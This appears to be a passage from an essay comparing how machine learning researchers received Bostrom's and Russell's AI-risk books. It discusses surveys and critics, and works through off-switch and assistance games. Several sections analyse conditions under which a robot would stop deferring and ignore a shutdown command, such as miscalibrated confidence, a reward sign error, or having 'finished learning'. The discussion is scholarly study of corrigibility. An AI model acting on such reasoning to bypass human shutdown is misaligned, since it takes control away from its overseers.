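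Russell also asks more of researchers than Bostrom, who mainly wanted more talented people to work on the control problem and left everyone else free to carry on. Russell quotes with approval Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic. Hanson objects that Russell's "ask is actually much larger", because Russell wants AI and its neighbouring disciplines to replace their basic method. Russell's 2022 essay supports Hanson's reading. In it, Russell calls for researchers to rebuild search, game playing, planning and reinforcement learning without the assumption of a known objective.

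Hanson thinks Russell has not made a good enough case for such a costly change. He compares the warning to telling people in the year 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons, when they could have done little with the information. He also suggests that future AI might consist of many narrow services, none with the global reach that Russell's argument depends on.

Russell claims less than Bostrom about speed and mechanism, but he claims at least as much about where the field's present methods lead and asks more of the people who use them. Alexander may partly have noticed a difference in tone. He writes that *Human Compatible* still contains all the strange material, but that Russell makes it sound normal by building up from social media and self-driving cars. He also finds Russell's book much more accessible than Bostrom's, which fits poorly with the idea that Russell won over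 ML researchers by being more technical. If technical framing helped him, it probably came from the papers behind the book.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the alignment problem a formal definition. Russell was a coauthor, and he later renamed the model the assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, who act at each step in a shared world. The reward at each step is

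R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences. Both players receive this same reward, but only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and updates it by watching what the human does.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if alone, but in the assistance game she has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

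Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that took this as expert behaviour, and initially thought all values of θ equally likely, would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn but signals that she is nearly indifferent. A robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Teaching the robot is therefore her best strategy, even though the rules of the game don't include teaching.

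Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its beliefs about θ, without keeping a full history. This makes the problem much easier to solve than general games of its type, though still hard. An ML researcher could work on it without believing that machines threaten humanity, because the paper also offers it as a model for self-driving cars and personal assistants.

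### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, studies a simple special case of the assistance game that bears on catastrophe. A robot can take an action at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure whether the action is good for her.

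Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who judges perfectly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the human blocks the action only when it is bad. The robot's own objective therefore gives it a reason to leave its off switch working. A robot certain that the action was worth +10 would expect +10 whether or not it deferred, so it would gain nothing by deferring. Russell and his coauthors proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

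Researchers usually replace an uncertain reward with its average, here 2, and let the machine maximise that. This is harmless if the machine can never learn more about the reward, but the result shows that it is a mistake when a person who can switch the machine off knows something the machine doesn't.

Now suppose the human errs with probability e, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Deferring is then worth

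0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when e exceeds 0.4, so a robot in this position would defer even to a very unreliable supervisor. The paper also gives an example where deferring would be a mistake, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show him a big red off switch.

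The same calculation gives a general rule for actions worth +10 or −10. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, acting at once is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is better only while e is less than 1 − p, so the robot defers as long as it thinks the human is less likely than itself to be wrong. Most published objections concern what happens when this condition fails.

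### Objections and replies

*Human error.* *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers an assistant that is more confident than the robot in the example above, which was far from sure of itself. The assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Alice, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants, the assistant does better by booking without asking. An error rate above 1.2% seems easy to reach, since Alice might mishear the question, lie, or be wrong about her own wishes.

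Russell and several of the same colleagues had already argued that robots should sometimes disobey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when people are not perfectly rational, an ideal robot that infers their preferences does better on average than one that follows every order. A self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who presses the wrong button. The proof assumes that the robot's model of people is right. When the model is wrong, the researchers advise designers to err on the side of obedience, for instance by having the robot consider too many possible human concerns rather than too few. In their analysis, robots obeyed more when their models included irrelevant concerns, and obeyed too little when their models left out something people cared about.

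The off switch can fail when the robot starts with wrong beliefs, which is when people most need it. In the earlier example, the action is really good with probability 0.6. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5 and acting is worth 2. But if the designers mistakenly program the robot to believe that the probability is 0.95, it will calculate that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, and will go ahead.

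*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a starker example. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a sign error in the reward function, which makes the robot count a large loss as a large gain. Half of these faulty robots, or 5% of the total, face a situation in which the error loses the human 50 points, and they ignore her instruction to shut down. This lowers the average result by 2.5 points. The best possible outcome is only 2 points, so no strategy lets the human come out ahead on average. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the shutdown command fixes this, unless the robot can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works. Carey advises relying on one small component that engineers can check thoroughly, since they are unlikely to get a robot's entire set of beliefs right.

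Neth's more damaging conclusion is that if the robot's willingness to defer depends on its starting beliefs about human preferences, designers have to specify those beliefs correctly. That is presumably just as hard as writing down the correct objective, and Russell introduced uncertainty because nobody can do that. Russell's defenders can answer that mistakes in a broad set of beliefs matter less than mistakes in a single fixed objective, because evidence can correct them. This is true only if the beliefs give the true preferences some probability, and a robot that considers every possibility may learn very slowly.

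*The machine that has learned enough.* As the robot learns, p approaches 0 or 1 and its reason to defer shrinks. At p = 0.99, it will overrule a human who errs more than 1% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned all it can from watching people has no reason to let them correct it. The review *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* credits Russell with a partial answer, which is to ensure that the machine's beliefs include the truth and can expand to cover concerns it hadn't considered. The reviewer doesn't see how this helps once a machine has finished learning.

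If the machine has really learned what people want, its disobedience may be harmless or even welcome. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug. But a machine that wrongly believes it has finished learning would also stop deferring, and people would have trouble telling it apart from one that is right. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Russell and his coauthors add that an off switch would remain useful even if the machine knew a person's preferences exactly, because she might know some fact about the world that it does not.

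*What the machine knows and people don't.* The original model assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell again coauthored, drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant can see whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the user knows which version she has. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while new code is worth −5 on the old system and +5 on the new one. If all four cases are equally likely and the assistant always asks, the best average result is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even though the user makes no mistakes and the assistant shares her goals, the best arrangement has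 it act without asking her half the time.

Other papers relax further assumptions. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, found that small changes, such as playing more than one round or penalizing requests for human feedback, can remove the incentive to defer. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether the incentive survives when several machines interact. It may not, because a machine that expects a rival to act first loses by waiting for approval.

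These results are a serious problem for Russell's solution, at least as a guarantee, though Neth accepts the broader idea of teaching machines as they go instead of giving them a fixed reward. The objections also don't refute Russell's account of the danger, which could be real even if his solution is unreliable. If anything, they suggest that controlling a capable machine is harder than the original theorem implied.

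The technical framing of the off-switch problem let critics find the exact error rate at which the off switch stops working, and it let Russell co-author a counterexample to his own earlier assumptions. Nobody can do the same with the treacherous turn as Bostrom stated it. An ML researcher might reasonably prefer an argument she can check and improve, even if she thinks it is no more likely to be true.

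### What "only the framing changed" would have to mean

Others besides Russell also stopped relying on a fast takeoff. In his 2019 essay *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk*, Tom Adamczewski identified three features of Bostrom's case: misaligned goals as the source of the danger, a sudden jump in capability, and existential catastrophe as the likely result. He found that newer arguments dropped one or more of these. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace were still concerned about alignment but no longer assumed a sudden jump, arguing that people could lose control of the future gradually. Others worried about misuse of AI, war between great powers, or competition that slowly wears away human values. Adamczewski complained that it was often unclear which argument motivated the people working on AI risk.

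*Human Compatible* is part of this shift, so some of the difference between the two books reflects how the whole debate had changed by 2019. A researcher who dismissed Bostrom but later warmed to Russell might have warmed to Christiano or Grace as well, because she was responding to a change in the argument.

The Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the older arguments in a 2018 talk and a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He thought they relied heavily on assuming a sudden jump in capability and on treating a machine's intelligence and goals as separate parts. He pointed out that in machine learning, training shapes both together. If capability grows gradually, engineers will see bad behaviour in weak systems and have a chance to correct it before building strong ones. He also argued that even if most possible goals would be dangerous, engineers won't necessarily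 end up with a dangerous one, because they don't choose goals at random.

Part of this criticism applies to Russell too. A fast takeoff explained why people couldn't fix their mistakes as they went along, and once Russell stops relying on it, he needs another explanation. One that he offers draws on social media. He argues that algorithms that maximise clicks can get more of them by making users' preferences more predictable. Companies deployed these systems widely before anyone understood the effects. The example shows that people can be slow to correct a bad objective even when nothing happens suddenly, but not that they would be too slow to prevent a catastrophe.

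Russell changed more than the framing of Bostrom's argument. He kept Bostrom's premises, estimate of the danger and proposals only in places, where he put them in the language of objectives and decision processes. Russell's vacuum robot illustrates the same point as Bostrom's paralysed smiles in a different style, and his assistance game starts from much the same idea as Bostrom's sealed envelope. The two books differ in substance on takeoff, world domination and what researchers should do next.

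A student looking for a thesis topic might choose assistance games, from Russell's research programme, because they contain solvable problems, without changing her mind about the danger of AI. A large number of papers on assistance games would therefore not show that Russell had changed researchers' beliefs, and a survey might find that he hadn't.

An ML researcher's stated reasons for rejecting *Superintelligence* can help explain why she later accepted *Human Compatible*. If she objected to the fast takeoff, she could accept Russell's book without being swayed by his name or style. If she objected to a claim both books make, such as that machines would resist shutdown, and then accepted it from Russell with no new evidence or argument, the messenger or the framing is a much better explanation.

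## How machine learning researchers received Bostrom's Superintelligence

Most of the AI researchers who criticised the argument of *Superintelligence* in print between 2014 and 2019 attacked one of its premises or thought the danger too distant to work on. Few mentioned that Bostrom was a philosopher. Several didn't name him and were responding to the public alarm that Musk and Hawking had helped to raise, so their remarks aren't evidence of what they thought of his book.

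Among these critics, Andrew Ng, Thomas Dietterich, Michael Littman and François Chollet are clearly ML researchers, and Eric Horvitz and Oren Etzioni have also published on systems that learn from data. Ernest Davis works mainly on commonsense reasoning, Rodney Brooks is best known for robotics, and Yorick Wilks worked on language. These three were AI researchers, and Davis wrote one of the fullest responses, but their views are weaker evidence of what ML researchers thought.

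### Bostrom's survey of experts

Bostrom had approached the field before *Superintelligence* came out. In 2012 and 2013, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people, telling them that he would use the results in the book. They asked when people expected machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, how soon superintelligence would follow, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports 170 replies.

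| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Median chance of superintelligence within two years of them | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 6% |
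| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 8% |

On average, the most-cited authors gave an 8% chance of an existential catastrophe if such machines arrived and a further 13% chance of a result that was bad on balance, so they did not treat the danger as absurd. But they saw little chance of superintelligence within two years of that arrival, and Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts days at most. Prominent AI researchers therefore doubted a fast takeoff, one of his central premises, before they could have read the book.

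These figures come from only 29 replies, so two respondents who were certain of catastrophe would produce an average of about 7% even if everyone else answered zero.

Response rates were highest at the conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. They assumed most people in the other two groups had never heard of them. The pattern fits the finding from peer review that specialists are more willing to read something when they know the name on the invitation, but there are other explanations. The Greek researchers got the request through a mailing list, and heavily cited professors probably ignore many questionnaires.

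The main complaint about Müller and Bostrom's survey was about its sample. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. The largest group came from the AGI conferences, and he expected people who work directly on general intelligence to favour early dates. Early in 2017 he asked 200 authors from two leading AI conferences the same question about dates, and their median year for a 50% chance was 2061. Readers of a news article who took his survey gave 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's overall figure of 2040.

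The sample explains only part of this gap, since even the most-cited authors had said 2050. The analysis also had problems. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a paper on a later survey, notes that Müller and Bostrom collected probability distributions but reported only descriptive statistics. They also left "never" answers out of their averages, and 28 people had given that answer for the 90% level, so the published median of 2075 is too early.

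Some people objected to being surveyed. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed silent for similar reasons, so they pressed 28 people who hadn't replied. Three answered, too few to draw a conclusion from.

### Davis's review

Davis (2014) reviewed the book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* three months after it appeared, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed the review the following March. He called the opening chapters, on the possible routes to superintelligence, the best survey of the material he had seen, but he thought the rest had serious flaws.

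Bostrom's takeoff equation treats intelligence as a single number, and Davis argued that the case for a fast takeoff depends on this simplification. He wrote that making a machine ten times faster only saves time, because the slower machine could do the same work if its users waited ten times as long. (In a race or a war, saving time may be what matters.) He also doubted that greater intelligence always brings greater power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice. Davis asked what would follow if the comparison were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but have not taken over the world.

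Davis's other main objection was that Bostrom exaggerated how hard it would be to make a machine behave ethically. A machine that could manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and Davis couldn't see what would then stop engineers from getting it to follow that morality. He suggested choosing a list of admirable people, all dead so that the machine couldn't change their minds, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He also proposed putting an off switch inside the robot where it couldn't reach, perhaps one that triggers a small grenade.

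Bostrom's answer to the point about ethics was that understanding a value doesn't make a machine care about it. Davis's instruction works only if engineers already know how to make a machine follow instructions as they intended. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that shared many of Bostrom's concerns, also complains that Davis attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made. Bostrom had never said that building an intelligent machine would be easy, or that it would be omnipotent. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the takeoff equation. Russell also rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence, so Davis could have kept this objection and still accepted much of *Human Compatible*.

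Some of Davis's remarks concern style. He wrote that Bostrom describes horrible scenarios "in grisly detail" and makes "prophecies" of "messianic benefits". Bostrom had suggested restraining a machine by persuading it that it might be living in a simulation whose owners would punish it. Davis saw this as belief in a God who punishes sin, reworded for "twenty-first century philosophers". But his main objections do not depend on Bostrom's profession. He was also not complacent about the danger, and did not object to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence, which is more than Bostrom asked for.

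The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed the book at even greater length, in more than 30 journal pages that also covered two other works. In his own *Superintelligence* (2015), Goertzel called the book "celebrated" and took Bostrom to want heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with only a small set of government-approved researchers allowed to build it. This reading makes the book sound more restrictive than Bostrom's main request, that more people work on the control problem. Miles Brundage, a policy scholar and so not part of the ML audience, complained in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas "abound".

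### Objections to an intelligence explosion

Several ML researchers thought the mathematics of computation ruled out a sudden leap to superintelligence. In January 2015 Littman, who works on reinforcement learning at Brown University, called enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". According to *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015), Littman argued that many of the problems involved in human intelligence are NP-complete. Every known exact method for solving such problems can take time that grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger, so better hardware would bring smaller and smaller gains. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer that can handle 40 items in an hour could handle 41 if it were twice as fast, and only 50 if it were a thousand times faster.

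This is a good reason to doubt Bostrom's fastest scenarios, but it doesn't limit machines to human-level ability. People don't solve the hardest cases exactly either. They settle for approximate answers, and a machine could far outperform people by finding better ones.

The same month, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) treated fears of superintelligence in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* as an example of the anxieties that new technologies naturally generate, and wrote that AI doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction. Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and Horvitz was a former president.

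They returned to the subject that October in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in Communications of the ACM. Like Littman, they thought an intelligence explosion ran counter to what researchers know about the limits of algorithms. They conceded that no one had studied the possibility formally and that a machine redesigning itself might still make significant jumps. They urged colleagues to concentrate on more immediate problems, but also asked for deeper study of superintelligence.

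They called one of those nearer problems the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a machine takes an order too literally. A self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that many of the stories about out-of-control superintelligences are variations on this theme. Their remedy, a machine that reasons about what people intend and knows when to stop and "ask for directions", is close to what Russell proposed in his book four years later. They already accepted the premise he would build on, that machines can take orders too literally, and he would play down the premise they doubted. This suggests that they might have welcomed his version from almost anyone.

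The most sweeping attack came in late 2017 from Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In his own summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet writes that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. Because the environment is currently the bottleneck, in his view, improving the brain alone would not set off an explosion.

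Chollet also mocked the idea that intelligence is "a kind of superpower". MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. It adds that Go programs had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves, so a sudden gain in ability doesn't require the process Chollet was attacking. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to the essay's appeal to a theorem that no method beats blind search on random problems. He called the theorem trivial. Real problems aren't random, and if the theorem ruled out very intelligent machines, it would seem to rule out intelligent people too.

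*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) tries to refute Bostrom with a mathematical model. It argues that his scenario requires a machine to get rapidly better at predicting its environment by modifying itself, and that a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent shows important limits on this improvement. Critics could therefore put at least one of Bostrom's premises into the field's own terms without waiting for an insider to do it.

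### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and led AI work at Google, was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he made the most quoted remark of the debate. In a February 2015 interview, he compared trying to stop AI from becoming evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was "just so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". He repeated the comparison in a 2016 talk, where he spoke of "killer robots" (Higginbotham, 2016), and again in 2017 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

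The full interview, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, is less contemptuous of outsiders than the remark sounds on its own. The journalist, not Ng, describes Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Ng spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and said nothing about anyone's credentials. He disputed how urgent the problem was and didn't mention Bostrom.

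Ng conflated two reasons for waiting, that the danger is far off and that no one can do anything useful about it yet. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), written for the World Economic Forum, had already addressed the first. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued for starting safety research early because the work would take several decades. The assistance game of 2016 partly addressed the second reason by giving researchers a well-defined problem to work on. Ng was still talking about Mars the following March, so the new mathematics had apparently not changed his mind, if he had seen it.

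Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, was blunter about who was raising the alarm. Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), a reprint of his essay, begins with "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". He accused them of confusing recent progress in deep learning with progress towards machines that have intentions. He thought that, with spectacular luck, the next 30 years might bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard, and that malevolent AI was probably centuries away. He cited an analysis of 95 forecasts, in which experts did not differ from non-experts, as evidence that nobody can predict such dates. That evidence applies equally to his own estimate of centuries.

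Brooks used the Roomba to show how far machines are from malice. It circles over dirt until the dirt is gone, but it doesn't know that people exist. A bad objective is enough to make the vacuum robot in Russell and Norvig's textbook misbehave, even if it doesn't know that people exist either. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, made a similar objection to Brooks's the following month, saying that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" (reprinted in The Dragon's Tales, *TIme to Talk Intelligently About AI*, 2014). He meant that a smart computer need not have a will or goals of its own. But Bostrom was worried about machines that pursue goals people have given them.

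MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) blames stereotypes for such misunderstandings. It suggests that someone whose day job is testing edge-detection algorithms will be tempted to see Bostrom and Hawking as naive technophobes afraid of a robot uprising. If so, researchers were reacting to the messenger without discussing his credentials. But MIRI was a party to the dispute, and Brooks's essay doesn't mention Bostrom.

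### Etzioni's poll and Russell's reply

In March 2016 the AAAI sent 193 of its fellows an anonymous one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records that the question began with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, and continued, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, including Brooks, Norvig and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

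| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The question named Bostrom and his book, so the fellows may have been reacting to him as well as to the idea. There is no way to tell, because no second version of the question omitted his name.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows saw no foreseeable danger. He also quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

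By Etzioni's reasoning, Russell and Bostrom would both count as people who saw no threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom had written that his argument did not require an imminent breakthrough, and he thought the experts in his own survey gave too little weight to late dates. Early that November, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They accused Etzioni of making an ad hominem attack "under the pretext of disputing his survey results".

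Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni had never asked whether AI was a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about this, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The two surveys roughly agreed on dates. Dafoe and Russell said Etzioni could just as well have written that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. Walsh had his own doubts about Müller and Bostrom's sample, but he also found Etzioni's question ambiguous and its answers too coarse to support many conclusions.

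They were right about the poll. A fellow who answered "never" rejected Bostrom's first premise, but one who answered "more than 25 years" could have held any view about the danger. They were less careful with the older survey. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers but didn't mention that only 29 had answered, so "more than half" could mean 15 people.

Etzioni had also repeated the charge that gloomy predictions ignore the benefits of AI. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense. They argued that engineers who study meltdowns are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity, and pointed out that Bostrom had described a wonderful future if people solved the control problem. They answered confident claims that superintelligence would never come with the example of Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less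 than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

At the end of the reply, they restated the danger in terms an ML researcher would use, writing that it comes from deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". They left out fast takeoffs and world domination. Russell was defending Bostrom's conclusion with the argument he would make three years later in *Human Compatible*.

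Etzioni's response appeared below the reply. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said that he had also apologised to Bostrom by email. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he stood by his data and still disagreed on many of the details. Having an insider defend Bostrom may have helped to get him the apology. The defence was not wholly independent, however, because Dafoe was a research associate of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, as the institute noted when it announced the article.

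### How often critics mentioned Bostrom's standing

| Critic | Target | Words that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Davis, 2014 | Premises; style in places | "one-dimensional value"; "grisly detail" |
| Brooks, 2014 | Standing, premises, urgency | "in tech but not AI" |
| Etzioni, 2014 | Premise | "equates intelligence with autonomy" |
| Littman, 2015 | Premise | "purely science fiction" |
| Ng, 2015 | Urgency | "just so far away" |
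| Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015 | Premise, urgency; standing in passing | "mostly from outside of computer science" |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Urgency, standing | "beyond the foreseeable horizon"; the Trump comparison |
| Chollet, 2017 | Premise | "no such thing as general intelligence" |
| Wilks, 2019 | Style and origins | "science fiction has been a motivation" |

The standing of the people warning about AI comes up in three of the nine cases. Only the anonymous fellow's insult was about Bostrom personally. Brooks complained about a group of famous people. Dietterich and Horvitz cited Bostrom's book for the statement that the people raising the alarm came mostly from outside computer science, but they didn't use this as an argument against them.

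Critics mentioned science fiction more often than credentials. Littman dismissed the scenario as science fiction, Dietterich and Horvitz did much the same in January 2015, and Brooks and Etzioni brought up films. Wilks (2019) later argued in a lecture at Gresham College in London that science fiction had helped to motivate the idea's revival in Bostrom's book. The book's philosophical style and many thought experiments may have encouraged this association. But being an insider would not have protected Russell from it, since his own first article on the subject was nominally a film review.

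These written reactions probably understate how much Bostrom's standing mattered. Researchers who dismissed the book because a philosopher wrote it had little reason to read or review it, and "he isn't one of us" is an embarrassing argument to publish. Suppose 200 researchers dismissed the book because of its author and 1% of them said so publicly, while 20 objected to the fast takeoff and half of them published their objections. We would then find two dismissals of the author and ten objections to the takeoff in print. The comparison with Trump is a rare example of a private remark that was published, and only because Etzioni quoted someone who had been promised anonymity.

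Bostrom's reputation has since changed for reasons unrelated to the book. In January 2023 he publicly apologised for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in the 1990s, and in April 2024 the Future of Humanity Institute closed. These events came too late to explain what researchers wrote between 2014 and 2019, but either could affect how they respond to his name today.

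## Endorsements, research and teaching after Human Compatible

Two winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, endorsed *Human Compatible* when it came out. Judea Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles, is known for work on probabilistic reasoning and cause and effect. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, is one of the founders of deep learning. Both now think that people could lose control of advanced AI. But only Pearl has said that the book convinced him of this, and neither has taken up the remedy it proposes.

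### Pearl's conversion

CHAI, the Berkeley centre, collected the endorsements on publication day in *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019). Pearl wrote that the book "made me a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling superintelligent machines, and added, "Unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI." This is the clearest statement by a prominent AI researcher that it mattered who gave the warning.

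Pearl credits the book with changing his mind, then tells readers why they should trust Russell. He doesn't say that he changed his mind because of who Russell is, and he doesn't name the alarmists. Bostrom fits the description, but so do Musk and Hawking, and Pearl doesn't mention *Superintelligence*. He may have been comparing a book he had read with warnings he knew only from the news.

Of the eleven endorsers CHAI quotes by name, six also praise Russell's credentials, calling him a pioneer, a leading authority or something similar. Bengio is not one of the six. He and Pearl are the only two of the eleven known mainly for AI research. Publishers tend to seek endorsements from people they expect to like a book, and they don't print the refusals. Even so, some sympathetic readers treated the endorsements as evidence. The reviewer in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* wanted to know how Russell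 had argued convincingly enough to win such praise from two Turing Award winners.

Pearl's interviews are better evidence, because he wasn't promoting a book of Russell's in them. In *Judea Pearl*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he was concerned because people were building "a new species" that could exceed their abilities and that they might not control. He added that he felt helpless to contribute to the argument because he knew so little. Fridman released the episode in December 2019, but the two mention that it is Father's Day, which suggests they recorded it in June, about four months before Russell's book came out. Pearl may have read the manuscript by then, but if he hadn't, he was already worried before he read it.

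Pearl described his earlier confidence in an interview with Dana Mackenzie, his coauthor on *The Book of Why* (2018). Asked in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023) what ethical guidelines he would recommend for AI, Pearl said that he "used to feel safe about AI". He had compared intelligent machines to teenagers, who think faster than their parents but mostly turn out well with education. Now he imagined teenagers a hundred million times faster, and he didn't know how to begin to talk about controlling them. Mackenzie reminded him that their book had discussed giving machines a capacity for regret, so that they could compare what happened with what would have happened if they had acted differently. Pearl expected regret and responsibility to be part of advanced AI eventually, but said that a machine might still decide to dominate the world.

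When Pearl still felt safe, he evidently doubted Bostrom and Russell's shared claim that giving machines good values will be unusually hard. Russell's weaker assumptions about takeoff can't explain a change of mind on that point. If *Human Compatible* caused the change, a messenger or framing effect is a plausible explanation. But Pearl was speaking a few months after the release of GPT-4, which was much more capable than its predecessors, and he didn't mention Russell.

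Pearl's reasons for worrying also differ somewhat from Russell's. Russell's central case is a machine that pursues a badly specified objective. Pearl described a machine that tries out dominating the world, decides that it's fun and carries on. He compared this to *Homo sapiens* wiping out the Neanderthals, which resembles Russell's gorilla problem. Pearl's machine also resembles the one with a will of its own that Etzioni had accused the public of imagining. Pearl seems to have accepted Russell's conclusion without relying on his technical framing. This suggests that Russell himself influenced Pearl more than the framing did, although a few remarks in interviews are weak evidence.

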